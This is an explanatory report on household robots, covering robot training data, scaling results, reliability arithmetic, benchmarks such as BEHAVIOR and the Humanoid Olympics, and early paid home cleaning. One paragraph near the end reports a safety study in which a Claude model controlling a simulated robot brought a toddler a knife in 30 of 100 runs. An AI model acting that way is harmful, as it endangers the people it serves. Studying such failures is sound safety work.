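This worked because π0.7 could already grasp handles and put things down. An instruction to open a fridge doesn't specify where to hold the handle, how hard to pull or when to let go. Ai and colleagues partly supply these details with a separate model that generates a picture of what the robot's cameras should see a few seconds later. The picture can show the gripper around the handle, but not directly how hard to pull.

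Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LaMP*, argue that vision-language models also represent scenes mostly as flat images with meanings attached. The policy has to work out depth and three-dimensional motion from the demonstrations alone, which makes it unreliable when the camera or the objects move. They trained an extra network to predict how 400 points in a scene would move in three dimensions, and gave its predictions to the action expert. On a simulated set of long tasks, the policy succeeded 97 per cent of the time with the extra network and 78 per cent without it. On simpler tasks that mainly varied the objects, the difference was less than one percentage point. Small errors in judging distance may build up over a long task, which would explain why the network helped more there.

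Information about contact is harder to add. DeMaVLA receives three camera views, an instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and ALOE receives much the same, so neither has direct information about what the robot's fingers touch. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the humanoid robot developer Figure, describes a policy that also uses cameras in the palms and touch sensors in the fingertips.

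Acting in a scene also requires faster responses than describing one. A model can take a second or two to answer a question about a photograph, but a robot holding a slipping towel can't wait that long. Figure's *Helix* describes the company's original model, in which a slow part interpreted the scene and the instruction while a fast part produced 200 commands a second. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* reports that a robot with this design learned to trace a towel's edge with its thumb and to put back extra towels it had picked up by mistake. The robot had no explicit model of the cloth's shape.

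Training on images and text may not be the best starting point for a robot. In the household tests described earlier, a model trained only on images and text before tuning never completed a task. For Helix 2.5, from September 2026, Figure started with random parameters rather than a vision-language model and trained the network on a large collection of recorded human behaviour, according to the Tencent technology news article *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. The company then tuned the model on recordings of three chores.

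Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Helix 2.5 completed 56 per cent of its trials in unfamiliar homes, compared with 9 per cent for the same model trained without recordings of people. This is good evidence that watching people helps robots learn chores. It also counts against Brooks's view that robots can't learn much dexterity that way, although tidying toys and making beds require less dexterity than lighting a match. The result doesn't show that human behaviour is a better foundation for training than images and text, because the model that scored 9 per cent had learned from neither.

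The comparison with Helix 02 is more relevant because that model did start from a vision-language model. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much task data, even though Helix 02 had practised in the place where Figure tested it. But Figure changed more than the starting point between the two models. A fairer test would train two otherwise identical models on the same chores, one starting from images and text and the other from human behaviour.

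## How much robot data exists and where more could come from

There is no public stock of robot data comparable to the text used to train language models, so companies that train household robots have to make or buy most of their recordings. People had already written that text for their own reasons and put much of it online. *How to Train Your Robot* (Brian Potter, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text, where a token is a word or part of one. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020, on about 300 billion tokens, a thousandth of that amount.

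Text also supplies the right answers for training, because a developer can hide the next word of any sentence and train the model to predict it. One page therefore provides hundreds of examples. A cookery video doesn't give a robot the right answers in this way, because it contains no movement commands or force measurements.

### The 100,000-year gap

In an August 2025 Science Robotics article, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything used to train a large vision-language model. By comparison, the largest robot dataset reported by then contained about one year of recordings.

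Goldberg doesn't show the arithmetic, but Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, gives typical figures for a similar calculation. An adult reads about 300 words a minute, and a word averages 1.3 tokens, which makes 390 tokens a minute. Potter writes that the biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens. For a model trained on 20 trillion, the reading time is

20 trillion ÷ 390 ≈ 51 billion minutes ≈ 97,500 years

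without any breaks for sleep. The robot figure is also easy to check. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* reports that Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours in a year for its first model, and a year has 8,766 hours.

Goldberg concludes that at current rates a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years. This assumes that a robot needs as many hours of data as a language model, and that companies never collect faster. The second assumption is easy to relax. If N robots each record useful movements for a fraction u of the time, then

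years needed = 100,000 / (N × u)

A fleet of 1,000 robots working day and night would take 100 years to record this much data, and a fleet of 1,000,000 would take five weeks. If each robot recorded for only 2,000 hours a year, about what a full-time employee works, the smaller fleet would need about 440 years and the larger one about five months. Nobody has a million suitable robots. Amazon has a million robots, but only a few thousand are arms that pick things up.

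### Hours of reading and hours of movement

The assumption that a robot needs as many hours of data as a language model is harder to defend, because an hour is an odd unit for comparing text with movement. The size of Goldberg's gap depends on how fast he assumes the text is read, and it would have been 200,000 years if he had assumed someone reading aloud at 150 words a minute.

The gap shrinks about a hundredfold, to roughly 1,000 years, if it is measured in text tokens and robot command numbers instead of hours. An hour of reading contains about 23,000 tokens. A two-armed robot that takes 50 commands a second, with 14 numbers in each, uses about 2.5 million numbers an hour, not counting its camera images. But most of those numbers barely differ from the ones before them, and an operator who folds the same towel thirty times in an hour adds little new information after the first few times.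 Sawtell-Rickson points out that language carries information much more densely.

A household robot also may not need as much data as a model that can discuss tax law and organic chemistry. If the comparison were with the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3, the gap would be only about 1,500 years. Most robot policies also start from a vision-language model, so they don't have to learn what a saucepan is from robot recordings. Goldberg's figure is good evidence that robot data was very scarce in 2025, but it is a poor estimate of how much data robots need.

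### Six sources of data

Teleoperation provides the closest match to what a robot will later do, because the recordings come from the robot itself. Each hour of recording requires a robot and a person's full attention, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings turn out to be useful. The robots can be fairly cheap. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) mentions a pair of arms for about $2,000. If an operator earned $20 an hour, 100 hours of wages would equal the price of those arms, and the wages for 100,000 years of recordings would be about $17.5 billion. The electronics company Xiaomi says in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) that teleoperated recordings also tend to repeat a narrow range of tasks in a few places.

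Companies can avoid some of this cost by collecting data without a robot. A worker does chores with hand-held grippers fitted with cameras, and the device records where the grippers go. Xiaomi used more than 100,000 hours of such recordings from homes, shops, factories, offices and outdoor spaces. The start-up Generalist AI uses wearable pincers called "data hands", according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, and had half a million hours of data by April 2026. Generalist AI argues that people also move faster and more fluidly this way than when they steer a robot, partly because teleoperation has delays and doesn't let them feel force.

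The policy still has to adapt to a real robot's arms. Xiaomi used about 10,000 hours of further training data for this, including 7,200 hours recorded on its own robots. Generalist AI says its model needs only about one hour of robot data per task, but an engineer told The Robot Report that the tasks she described had also taken between 2 and 80 hours of human recordings.

First-person video is even cheaper to collect because a worker needs only a camera, and the worker can use all ten fingers. Dyna Robotics trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of footage of people cooking, tidying, folding and assembling things, and is aiming for ten million. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* explains that software estimates the missing movement data from wrist positions and signs of grasping.

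Goldberg was pessimistic about video. YouTube contains about 35,000 years of it, but he didn't expect anyone to work out how to recover precise three-dimensional movement from flat images in the foreseeable future. Much web footage is also unsuitable because it isn't filmed from the worker's viewpoint or doesn't keep the hands in view. Later experiments suggest that imprecise estimates of movement can still be useful. *HuRo* (2026) altered videos of people to look like robots, and training on them raised the average completion score from 51.5 to 80.3 per cent. But video hasn't replaced robot data. *UniWAM* (2026) found that human recordings helped only once the training data reached about 1,000 hours, and *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites a study in which too high a proportion of human data made the robot perform worse.

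Simulation uses computer time rather than paid labour, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. Goldberg says it works well for walking and flying but considers it unreliable for manipulation, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. FoldNet++ is an important exception, though it covers only T-shirts. Simulation could also have a smaller role, demonstrating tasks to a model that has already been trained. In Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026), researchers showed a model one simulated demonstration, and a real robot then did the task. The model's main training included no simulated data, so what it had learned about physical contact came from real recordings.

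A newer idea is to let robots practice in generated video. *DreamDojo* describes a model trained on 44,000 hours of first-person video to predict what a scene will look like after a given action. A robot could try out movements in these predicted scenes without breaking anything. However, the model has learned about contact only from how it looks, so it may convincingly show a grip holding when it would slip in reality.

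The remaining source is robots that already do paid work. Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sorted more than 100 million parcels. Customers pay for the work, so the recordings cost relatively little, but data from sorting parcels is of little use for handling shirts. Most factory robots provide even less variety because they repeat the same weld or spray the same panel. Household robots face what Dream Labs calls a chicken-and-egg problem. People won't buy one until it is useful, and it can't collect data in their homes until they buy it. Cars avoided this problem because people drove them every day before they had any autonomy.

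| Collection | What it contains | Hours | Years, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence's first model | Teleoperation | 10,000 | 1 |
| Xiaomi | Hand-held grippers | 100,000 | 11 |
| Ambi Robotics | Robots sorting parcels | 190,000 | 22 |
| Generalist AI | Wearable pincers | 500,000 | 57 |
| Dyna Robotics | First-person video | 1,000,000 | 114 |
| Goldberg's estimate for language models | Text and images | 880,000,000 | 100,000 |

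Within a year, the largest collection went from about 1/100,000 of Goldberg's target to about 1/900, measured in hours. Most of that increase came from recording people instead of robots.

### Does more data predictably help?

Language models improved predictably as developers gave them more data, a pattern known as a scaling law. In November 2025, Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported a similar pattern for robots, based on 270,000 hours of recordings. After further training on a given task, the model's error in predicting the next movement followed

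L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the amount of earlier training data, and D_c and α are numbers fitted to the results. Each doubling of the data reduces the error by the same proportion. If α were 0.1, for example, a doubling would cut the error by 7 per cent, and halving it would take about 1,000 times as much data. Model size mattered too. Models with a billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with six or seven billion continued.

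A robot can predict movements well and still fail at a task, so tests of completed tasks are more useful. Xiaomi tested a robot on putting away shoes, packing a bag, and tidying a table and a sofa, in rooms and with objects that were absent from training. Without the first stage of training, which used gripper recordings, the robot succeeded in 26 per cent of attempts. With 2,500 hours of recordings in that stage it succeeded in 53 per cent, and with 20,000 hours in 75 per cent. The later training, which also included some gripper recordings, was identical each time, so this is good evidence that the extra recordings helped.

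Other companies and laboratories have also found gains, but often smaller ones:

| Study | Training data | Hours | Result | Average gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | Hand-held grippers | 2,500 to 20,000 | 53% to 75% | 24 points |
| *GE-Act 2.0*, one of two robots | Robot recordings | 300 to 30,000 | 13% to 31% | 9 points |
| DYNA-2 | First-person video | 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 20% to 53% | 11 points |

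The tasks and scoring differ, so the table can't show which kind of data is best. In *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), the robots attempted tasks without specific training for them, and the researchers didn't keep computation equal when they compared different amounts of data. *ZEGO* (2026) reports that the DYNA-2 figures are an average score over 14 tasks. Much of the press coverage instead quoted a rise from 20 to between 80 and 90 per cent, which came from a single manufacturing task.

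Two projections fit Xiaomi's results reasonably well but differ by a factor of 2,000 in how much data the robot would need to succeed 99 per cent of the time. Xiaomi's last doubling, from 10,000 to 20,000 hours, added 6 percentage points to the success rate. Four more gains of that size would bring the robot to 99 per cent at 320,000 hours, less than Generalist AI already has. But *The Curse of Precision* (2026) found that the failure rate followed a power law on three tasks, including inserting a peg. Xiaomi's failure rate fell by about a fifth in the last doubling, from 31 to 25 per cent. If it kept falling by a fifth each time, reaching 1 per cent would take 15 more doublings, or about 650 million hours, which is close to Goldberg's 100,000 years.

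Companies can also reduce failures by means other than collecting more general recordings. In April 2026 Generalist AI reported that its next model, GEN-1, had an average success rate of 99 per cent on tasks where GEN-0 managed 64 per cent and a model without the earlier training managed 19 per cent. GEN-1 folded T-shirts 86 times in a row. Its data had less than doubled since GEN-0, but the company had also added reinforcement learning and other improvements, so the rise from 64 to 99 per cent can't be credited to data alone. GEN-1.5 followed in August and succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts after seeing one demonstration and 83 per cent after brief training on five minutes of data, though only on short, simple tasks such as opening a jar. Generalist AI says it can't yet see where the improvement will level off.

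It has to level off somewhere. *EgoScale* (2026) measured the prediction error of models trained on up to 20,854 hours of first-person video and fitted it with

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

D is supposed to be in hours, but that would make the error negative above about 3,000 hours, so the formula presumably uses thousands of hours. Even then, the error would reach zero at about three million hours, which is impossible for a task people do in different ways.

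*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cautions that controlled studies are rare and that most success rates come from tens or hundreds of trials, which leaves the shape of each scaling curve uncertain. *EgoScale* found that models with lower prediction error performed better on real robots, but according to the survey, researchers haven't yet shown that this link is dependable. The survey's most consistent finding is that variety matters more than volume. *Scaling Dexterous Manipulation via Action Representation Pretraining* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. Success rates rose from 41 to 58 per cent as human recordings increased from 10 to 500 hours, but more data didn't always help, and the range of behaviours in the recordings seemed to matter as well. For the same number of hours, recordings from many kitchens are therefore probably much more useful than recordings from one.

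### Ten times more data for each step

Even a single chore requires much more data when conditions vary. Holson, a roboticist, told Scientific American that a robot trained on one table might fail on another, or under different lighting, or with a different sock. He estimates that each step towards generalisation takes about ten times more data, which turns days of collection into weeks or months. Suppose a robot needs 9 hours of examples to turn one kind of sock the right way out on one table. Three steps, perhaps to other socks, other rooms and other homes, would bring the total to 9,000 hours. The tenfold estimate is a rule of thumb rather than a measured law, but it shows why a robot that performs well in a demonstration may still need much more data before it is a useful product.

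General training could spread that cost over many chores. Xiaomi taught its fully trained model four new tasks, including loading a washing machine, with 36 hours of examples in total. The model succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts, compared with 40 per cent for π0.5. Holson could be too pessimistic about a robot that has already practised thousands of other chores, even if he is right about one that learns a single chore at a time.

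### Engineering or scale

In May 2025, six roboticists debated whether "data will solve robotics and automation" at a conference in Atlanta, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. The case for data relies heavily on *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton observed that general methods trained on large amounts of data had repeatedly overtaken methods carefully designed by experts. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang are among those who expect this approach to produce household butlers within a few years.

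Goldberg agrees learned models will eventually succeed, but he doubts investors and the public will wait. He wants companies to combine them with conventional engineering, such as calculating the joint angles that put a gripper in a given place, or planning a path around obstacles. Engineers can test, repair and replace each conventional component separately, and can sometimes guarantee how it will behave. This could make a robot reliable enough to sell for a narrow job. The data it collects while working can then help it learn related jobs. Ambi's machines went from sorting parcels to stacking them. Goldberg says the self-driving car company Waymo has benefited from a similar combination.

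This plan is harder to apply to housework. Robot vacuums are already in many homes, but they have no hands, so they can't collect data on folding shirts. Someone would need to find a narrow object-handling job that households, hotels or laundries will already pay for. Engineered methods also struggle with variety, as one of Berkeley's early laundry robots did with bundled-up socks.

In practice, the two sides' methods overlap more than their debate suggests. Generalist AI describes GEN-1 as a system with many components rather than just a trained model, and FoldNet++ trained its policies on data produced by hand-written rules. Goldberg and Generalist AI each have a commercial interest in their own approach.

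They still disagree about whether human recordings can replace robot ones. If they can, Goldberg's timetable looks far too slow, because Generalist AI was adding more than a year's worth of recordings every week by late 2025. If they can't, most of the growth since his article is of little use, and data from parcel-sorting robots may be more valuable. The results from Xiaomi and Dyna support using human recordings, and *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) cites a study in which an hour of human recordings could be more useful than an hour of robot data. But the robots in these studies still needed some robot data before they could do the work.

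## How reliably robots do chores in tests

With enough data, robots can learn to do some chores most of the time. A household needs them to finish nearly every time, which is difficult when a chore has many steps. If a chore has n steps and the robot completes each one with probability p, regardless of how the others went, its chance of completing the whole chore is pⁿ. For a chore with 20 steps:

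| Success at each step | Success at the whole chore |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |
| 99.95% | 99% |

A robot that completes the chore 99 per cent of the time can therefore fail only about once in 2,000 steps.

A robot that can correct its own mistakes doesn't have to be as precise. Suppose a chore has 20 steps and the robot completes each one 95 per cent of the time. Without retries, it finishes the chore 36 per cent of the time. If it notices every failure and tries once more with the same chance of success, it fails each step only 0.25 per cent of the time and finishes the chore 95 per cent of the time.

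A second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes a robot that made pour-over coffee and sometimes failed at two steps involving the filter. When it tried again, it succeeded 14 times out of 100 at one step and 8 out of 100 at the other. With an extra network that used the robot's recent history, it succeeded 94 and 82 times. In the 20-step example, retries that work 14 per cent of the time would raise overall success from 36 to 42 per cent, and retries that work 94 per cent of the time would raise it to 94 per cent.

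A robot can refold a shirt but can't undo breaking a glass, so it needs to be more reliable with dishes than with laundry. Folding 99.9 per cent of shirts properly would be excellent. But if a robot handled 50 dishes a day and broke one in every thousand, the household would lose a dish every 20 days, or about 18 a year, which would be expensive and annoying.

Showing that a robot is this reliable also takes a long test. As a rule of thumb, if a robot handles N dishes without breaking any, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true breakage rate is below 3/N. Showing that it breaks fewer than one in a thousand would take 3,000 dishes without a breakage, or 60 days at 50 a day. Many laboratory tests have about 20 attempts, and a robot that fails 14 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all 20.

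When the organisers of the RoboEval Challenge, a contest for simulated robots, ranked their leading entries in November 2026, the top three were too close to separate after 50 runs of each task (Larchenko, 2026, *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning*). The organisers then ran each task 1,000 more times. The three entries had success rates of 99.3, 99.1 and 98.9 per cent, and the differences in their overall scores were now statistically significant.

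### Six chores and five grades

Rivière and Denain used five grades in their February 2026 review of robot capabilities:

- early research stage: robots have done only fragments of the task
- significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints
- validated in lab: robots have shown most of the necessary abilities with reasonable reliability in controlled settings
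- pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, but in few places or with a narrow scope
- production deployment: robots do the task commercially and have proved their economic value

None of the six household tasks got beyond the middle grade.

| Chore | Grade | What robots had done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | Folded T-shirts and shorts with 95% success, and harder items such as jeans with 75% | Commercial use on a full range of clothes |
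| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Put things away, filled laundry baskets and made beds, including in unfamiliar homes | Regular success at the first attempt |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Loaded and started a dishwasher, washed a pan, wiped surfaces | A single robot that could do the whole job |
| Taking out the rubbish | Significant limits in lab | Carried a bag out of a building, dropped a bag into an outdoor bin | Lifting the bag out of an indoor bin and closing it |
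| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | Picked up a watering can and poured, sometimes onto leaves and the floor | Careful pouring, unfamiliar plants |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | Cooked meat, made a sandwich and an omelette | Pasta, salad, learning new recipes from a few examples |

The standards were fairly lenient. They allowed a folding robot to take ten times as long as a person and to start with any shirts already buttoned. Even the best dishwasher demonstration, by Figure, left out small cutlery.

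The robots were generally two to ten times slower than people. Figure's robot was only about 40 per cent slower at the dishwasher, but folding an inside-out T-shirt took a robot about 20 times as long as a person. Rivière and Denain don't consider speed a serious obstacle in the home, because the owner can do something else while the robot works. A load of laundry that a person folds in 20 minutes would take 100 minutes at a fifth of the speed, which hardly matters if nobody is waiting for it. Speed matters more in cooking, because food on the stove keeps cooking while the robot looks for a utensil.

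Transferring skills to new conditions may be a more serious problem, even for folding and tidying. A robot that works in a new house may still struggle with unfamiliar appliance controls, a nearly full dishwasher or dried food on a plate. These can be harder to handle than a new room, and the robots' developers had hardly tested for them.

Later results give more support to the grade for folding. In the tests described earlier, FoldNet++ and DeMaVLA each folded more than 90 per cent of garments that started in a heap or a basket. A pilot deployment, however, would require robots to fold varied clothes outside the laboratory. Figure's Helix 2.5 provides further evidence that robots can transfer their skills to new settings, but it succeeded 56 per cent of the time in unfamiliar homes, which suggests that "reasonable reliability" was a generous description of tidying.

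Progress on cooking and kitchen cleaning has been more limited. π0.7 learned to cook a sweet potato, but that is only one recipe. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, September 2026) connected the language model GPT Astra to a humanoid that had ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot gathered coffee bags on the island and threw away old milk and juice cartons. This transfer to a new kitchen is impressive, but the robot didn't wash up, load a dishwasher or wipe surfaces, so the result isn't enough to raise the grade for kitchen cleaning.

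### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

The best-known test of whether robots' skills transfer to unfamiliar real homes is Physical Intelligence's work with π0.5, a model from April 2025. According to Rivière and Denain, the company trained it on data from about 104 homes. Physical Intelligence tested it in three kitchens and three bedrooms in homes not in the training data. The robot had to put items in a drawer, clothes in a laundry basket and dishes in a sink. A person gave it only a general command, such as "place the dishes in the sink".

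Physical Intelligence reported that the robot consistently succeeded at various tasks in every home, but Rivière and Denain note that it often needed more than one try.

The company also compared π0.5 with a model trained in the test rooms, and π0.5 did nearly as well. This is strong evidence that unfamiliar rooms weren't the main cause of its remaining failures. If they had been, the model trained in them should have done much better.

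But all three tasks consist of picking things up and putting them down somewhere else. The kitchen task ended when the dishes were in the sink, so the robot didn't have to wash them. Six rooms are also too few to represent the variety of people's homes.

### Napkins and towels

Dyna Robotics has better evidence of reliability over long periods, but for much simpler work. In 2025 the company ran its DYNA-1 model on a pair of robot arms for 24 hours. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) describes the task as taking a cloth napkin from a stack, folding it four times and putting it in a bin. The arms folded more than 850 napkins at 60 per cent of human speed without anyone intervening, and succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time. Robotics & Automation News (2025) gives the total as more than 700, but either total implies only about four or five failures.

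If each napkin took six steps (picking it up, folding it four times and putting it down), a 99.4 per cent success rate implies about 99.9 per cent per step. That rate is close to what a 20-step household chore would need. But restaurant napkins are about the easiest cloth to fold, because they are all the same size and shape and come from the same stack.

The run also tested whether the robot could work for a long time without getting stuck, which short trials can miss. Robotics & Automation News writes that other robot models often get into states they can't recover from during long operation, and that their success rates on complex dexterous tasks tend to level off at about 80 per cent even in single attempts. A robot that gets stuck once every few hours could do very well in ten short trials and still need somebody to watch it all day.

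Dyna then put its robots to work at a business called Monster Laundry. Rivière and Denain report that the robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 per cent passed the quality check. At that rate, about 22 of the roughly 2,200 towels folded each day would fail. A laundry can easily handle this, because someone can refold a towel in a few seconds. By early 2026, Dyna's robots were running for up to 16 hours a day in hotels, laundries and other businesses, according to heise online.

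Household laundry is more varied than napkins. An improved model, DYNA-1i, folded shirts of different fabrics and sizes at about 40 an hour. It also worked in an office lobby, a car park and an exhibition hall, and with garments it hadn't encountered before, though apparently not with new types of garment. This suggests Dyna's approach can work for more than napkins, but the company's strongest evidence of reliability comes from the most uniform items it tested.

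### The Humanoid Olympics

Holson's household tasks tested a much wider range of skills. He announced them in September 2025 as the "Humanoid Olympic Games", with bronze, silver and gold tasks in each of five events: doors, laundry, tools, fingertips and wet work. For each task, he asked for an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot doing it by itself. The robot could take up to ten times as long as he had taken to do the task.

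The research institute IHMC Robotics soon won a bronze medal by getting a robot through a door with a round knob in 18 seconds. Physical Intelligence then completed 11 of the 15 tasks within months, according to Scientific American. Its robots used a key, spread peanut butter, went through a self-closing door, cleaned a window with a spray bottle and paper towels, and picked up mock dog mess with a bag. Physical Intelligence counted its results as gold in three events and silver in the other two.

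The number of completed tasks is a poor measure of reliability, because each medal required only one good video. At the company's average success rate of 52 per cent, a robot has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, and 97 per cent in five. Even a robot that succeeds 10 per cent of the time would probably produce a good video within 20 attempts.

On average, the robots got 72 per cent of the way through a task, counting successful attempts as 100 per cent. Failed attempts therefore got about 42 per cent of the way on average, and many of them stopped well short of finishing. Physical Intelligence says it didn't do everything it could to raise the success rates. The project was a quick test of what its general model could learn, and the company left out the reinforcement learning that had improved its results on other tasks.

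Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II* lists the tasks from the first round that were still unclaimed:

- pushing through a self-closing door with a lever handle
- hanging up a man's dress shirt
- peeling an orange without a tool
- using a key dropped into the robot's hand, without help from its other hand

He also set 15 harder tasks. Some need speed, such as catching a thrown egg or hammering in a nail. Others are ordinary housework:

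| Chore | What the robot has to do |
|---|---|
| Cleaning up ketchup | Wipe a large spill off a worktop with a sponge and leave no residue |
| Frying an egg | Cook it sunny side up and slide it onto a plate without breaking the yolk |
| Making a bed | Arrange two sheets, a duvet and decorative pillows |
| Fitting a sheet | Get all four corners of a fitted sheet onto a mattress |
| Changing a duvet cover | Put a cover on a duvet within 46 minutes |
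| Taking out the rubbish | Remove the bag, carry it through a door, down some steps and through a gate, then pull the outdoor bin to the kerb |

Holson included the ketchup because several readers had suggested that robots in earlier cleaning videos were waving a sponge around without cleaning much. This is a good criticism of many household tests. A robot can make all the right movements and still leave the worktop sticky, so testers need to check the result too.

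People also fail at some of these tasks. Holson says he slides the egg onto the plate without breaking it only two times out of three. For a task like that, it would make more sense to compare a robot with a typical person than with a 100 per cent success rate.

### How demonstrations mislead

Robot companies often speed up their videos. Rivière and Denain found footage of tidying that ran at up to ten times normal speed. In his second round, Holson stopped requiring normal-speed video because he thought he could not get companies to comply.

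A company can also show only its best take. In *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a simulated household robot completed 41 per cent of its tasks in official testing, but it would have scored 79.5 per cent if only its best takes had counted. With an uncut video, a company can't edit out mistakes made during an attempt, but viewers still can't tell how many attempts came before it.

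Familiar rooms and objects make a robot's tasks easier in ways viewers can't see. Rivière and Denain noticed that Physical Intelligence's robot turned its key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had trained on those locks. A person who can unlock one door can unlock almost any door, but we can't assume this of a robot. Brooks told Scientific American that people who see a robot do one thing assume it has a person's general competence.

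A person may also be helping the robot out of sight. Rivière and Denain thought the home robot Neo wasn't working autonomously in a video of it watering plants. Even in an honest test, somebody usually puts the cup back or crumples the shirt again between attempts. In a home, the robot has to start with things as it last left them.

*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that these resets make tests of real robots slow and expensive. One response is RoboArena, in which volunteers compare pairs of policies on real robots. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* likens the result to a chess rating, which takes relatively few tests to calculate. But a rating shows only which robot is better, so the highest-rated robot might still be useless at housework. The system is also open to manipulation, and some teams that volunteered as judges often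 didn't complete all their assigned comparisons.

### BEHAVIOR, a simulated household test

Resets are quick in simulation because a computer can restore a messy kitchen in seconds. The main household test of this kind is BEHAVIOR, from Stanford University. Stanford HAI's *BEHAVIOR Challenge Charts the Way Forward for Domestic Robotics* explains that each task specifies the starting conditions, the objects involved and what counts as success.

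The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge had 100 tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, in seven simulated houses. The robot had a wheeled base, a bending torso and two arms with simple grippers. Entrants could train on 20,000 demonstrations recorded by people who steered the simulated robot. The demonstrations lasted nearly six minutes on average, and the robot had one and a half times the average human time to finish each task.

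BEHAVIOR has two main measures. Full success means the robot met every condition of the goal, while the Q-score gives credit for partial progress. If the goal is to have five plates in the sink and the robot gets four there, it earns a Q-score of 0.8 but doesn't count as successful. A household would probably care more about full success, though partial progress is still useful.

Full success rates rose rapidly between the first two BEHAVIOR Challenge contests. The 2025 winner fully completed 12.4 per cent of attempts on the held-out test, according to the *Challenge Leaderboard*. He and colleagues report that the 2026 winner completed 48.2 per cent and their own second-placed system 41.2 per cent, even though there were twice as many tasks and less time for each.

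The new tasks don't fully explain the difference. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, whose team won in 2025, used an improved version of the same model in 2026 (*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, 2026). On the 50 tasks from the first contest, its Q-score rose from 0.26 to 0.37. With help from a language model on some of the other tasks, their entry fully completed 27.3 per cent of attempts in their own testing. That result would have won easily in 2025, but the entry came ninth in 2026.

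These results make a widely quoted statistic out of date. In April 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported Stanford's AI Index finding that robots fail about 88 per cent of household tasks. The figure presumably comes from the BEHAVIOR test, where the 2025 winner had the same failure rate. If so, it described one simulated robot rather than humanoids in people's homes. The lowest failure rate on the test has since fallen to about 52 per cent.

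Developers' own scores can also differ from official ones. The Shanghai team behind the coffee-making robot reported 45.4 per cent full success on BEHAVIOR's public test, but He and colleagues report that its official score on the private test was 30.9 per cent. The team may have entered a different version of its system. He and colleagues estimated their own result at 40.9 per cent, which was very close to their official score.

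Long chores give a robot more chances to fail, and Larchenko and colleagues found that a single failed grasp ended many attempts, partly because the demonstrations contained almost no examples of recovery. But their learned policy did much better on some tasks than others, with a Q-score of at least 0.75 on 13 tasks and zero on eight. It never attached a camera to a tripod, for example, and the test gives no credit for nearly attaching it. Slightly improving every step would do little for a chore with one step that the robot can't do at all.

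Larchenko and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control the robot on 14 of the hardest tasks. After practising and writing itself notes, Astra controlled the robot by writing short programs. Its average Q-score was 0.64, compared with 0.11 for the learned policy. The comparison favours Astra because the researchers chose most of these tasks after it did better on them in trials. Astra was also about 17 times slower than real time, and the simulation paused while it computed its next step, which would not happen in a real home.

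BEHAVIOR is a better test of long chores than of transfer, because entrants know all the tasks in advance and have 200 demonstrations of each. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a newer simulated test that emphasizes unfamiliar surroundings more. A language model practises each of ten household and industrial tasks five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

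BEHAVIOR's scores also depend only on whether the robot meets the stated goal. If the goal is to put plates in the sink, a robot that knocks over a lamp on the way loses no points unless the lamp is part of the goal. A robot that moves reliably can also make bad decisions. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (December 2026), Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues put Anthropic's Claude models in control of a simulated robot in six everyday situations. One of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. When the researchers described the same situations in writing, the models nearly always chose safely. The situations were designed to provoke failures, so failures should be much rarer in ordinary use.

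## Robots working in customers' homes

Salvador reports that Figure tested Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes, but these were company trials, not work for customers. By December 2026, at least two services were sending robots with arms to clean paying customers' homes. Other companies were still taking orders or preparing trials.

| Robot | How far it had got | Who helps it |
|---|---|---|
| Tau Robotics' humanoids, California | Paid visits since July 2026 | An operator elsewhere |
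| X Square's Quanta X1 Pro, Beijing and Shenzhen | Paid visits | A human cleaner in the same home |
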